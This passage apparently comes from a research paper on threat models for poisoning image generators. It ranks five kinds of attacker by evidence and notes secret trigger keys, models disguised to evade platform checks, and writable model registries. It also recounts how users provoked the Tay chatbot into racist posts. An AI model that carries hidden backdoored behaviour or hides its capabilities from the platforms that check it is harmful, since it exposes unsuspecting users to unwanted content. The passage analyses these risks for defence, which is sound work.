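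This objection is convincing when the attacker only wants the pictures. The two remaining reasons to poison a model are to show other people pictures they did not ask for and to hide what the model can do from the platform that hosts or runs it. Even then, an attacker can often get the same result more easily another way.

### Five possible attackers

| Attacker | Goal | Access and cost | Cheaper alternative |
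|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers of hidden sexual functions | Sell what a platform forbids | An adapter made on consumer hardware | An openly sexual model, or one with a misleading name |
| Protesters against AI art | Deter unlicensed training or the use of generators | Pictures posted online, or an adapter | Nightshade or a public campaign |
| Pranksters | Shock strangers | An adapter made on consumer hardware | Posting the picture directly |
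| Saboteurs and extortionists | Embarrass a service or make it pay | The service's model or its supplier; cost varies | Publishing the service's existing failures, or stealing data |
| Hate groups | Confront a community with hateful symbols | A checkpoint or adapter that the community uses | Posting memes where the community will see them |

The scenarios are ordered from most to least evidence. This order is a judgement of how well the known behaviour of real people supports each scenario, not of how much harm the attack would do.

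**Sellers of hidden functions** come first because people already disguise models to get round platform rules. For example, they moved banned Civitai models to Hugging Face under generic names. A seller could also hide a function behind a secret key like PoisonLoRA's, but no such sale is known. A misleading name is much simpler and works well enough while nobody tests the model, so a seller would need a backdoor mainly on a platform that checks models' output.

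**Protesters** are willing to poison training data, since artists post pictures treated with Nightshade. But Nightshade makes a model draw one harmless thing in place of another, and it affects only developers who collect the pictures. Sexual or violent output would mostly upset people who had never trained a model, and the protesters would probably lose public sympathy. NullBulge is weak evidence for this scenario, since its protest may have been only a cover for making money.

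The precedent for **pranksters** is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into posting racist messages in 2016. The incident, which INSS lists as poisoning, suggests that some people will corrupt a public AI system for amusement if it takes little effort. But Tay learned from its conversations, whereas most image generators do not change when people use them, so a prankster would have to build an adapter and persuade strangers to install it. The pilot by Chen and colleagues suggests that a copy of a popular style could attract users within a day. However, a prank works only if people see the picture, and those people can report it, so the adapter might be removed after a few complaints and never recorded in an incident database.

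**Saboteurs and extortionists** have a clear motive but a harder task. A company that trains its own model gives outsiders few openings. Smaller services are more exposed because the cost of training leads many to download a model or pay a contractor to train one, as Wu and colleagues point out. Attackers can also exploit carelessly secured registries, which are stores of packaged software. Trend Micro, which sells protection against such attacks, reports finding more than 8,000 exposed registries and says that 70% allowed outsiders to write to them. It counted 1,453 AI models that attackers could have exploited, but does not say how many generated images.

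A poisoned model would also give an extortionist limited leverage. The service can switch to a clean copy, whereas Disney could not recall its stolen messages once Kramer had published them. A saboteur who only wants to embarrass a company may not need to attack it. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Facebook's sticker generator drew children's cartoon characters holding weapons, with no known attacker involved. Poisoning would make more sense for a contractor with a grudge, who already has access and could make the failures frequent.

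**Hate groups** come last, although they are the attackers Wu and colleagues had most in mind. Their experiment shows that the attack would work, and the memes they used were already circulating on the message board 4chan. That circulation is also the main reason to doubt the scenario, since anyone can post a meme to thousands of people for free, while a poisoned model reaches only its own users. A word chosen to reach one community would also show the meme to everybody else who used it, including people likely to complain. Poisoning does add surprise, because a person meets the meme in answer to a harmless request, in a tool they had trusted. A group might value that enough to try, but no documented case involves one that did.

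Pranksters and hate groups are the attackers who would most want unsuspecting people to see the explicit or disturbing pictures. The only evidence for such attackers is a laboratory experiment and an incident ten years ago in which a chatbot produced inappropriate output.
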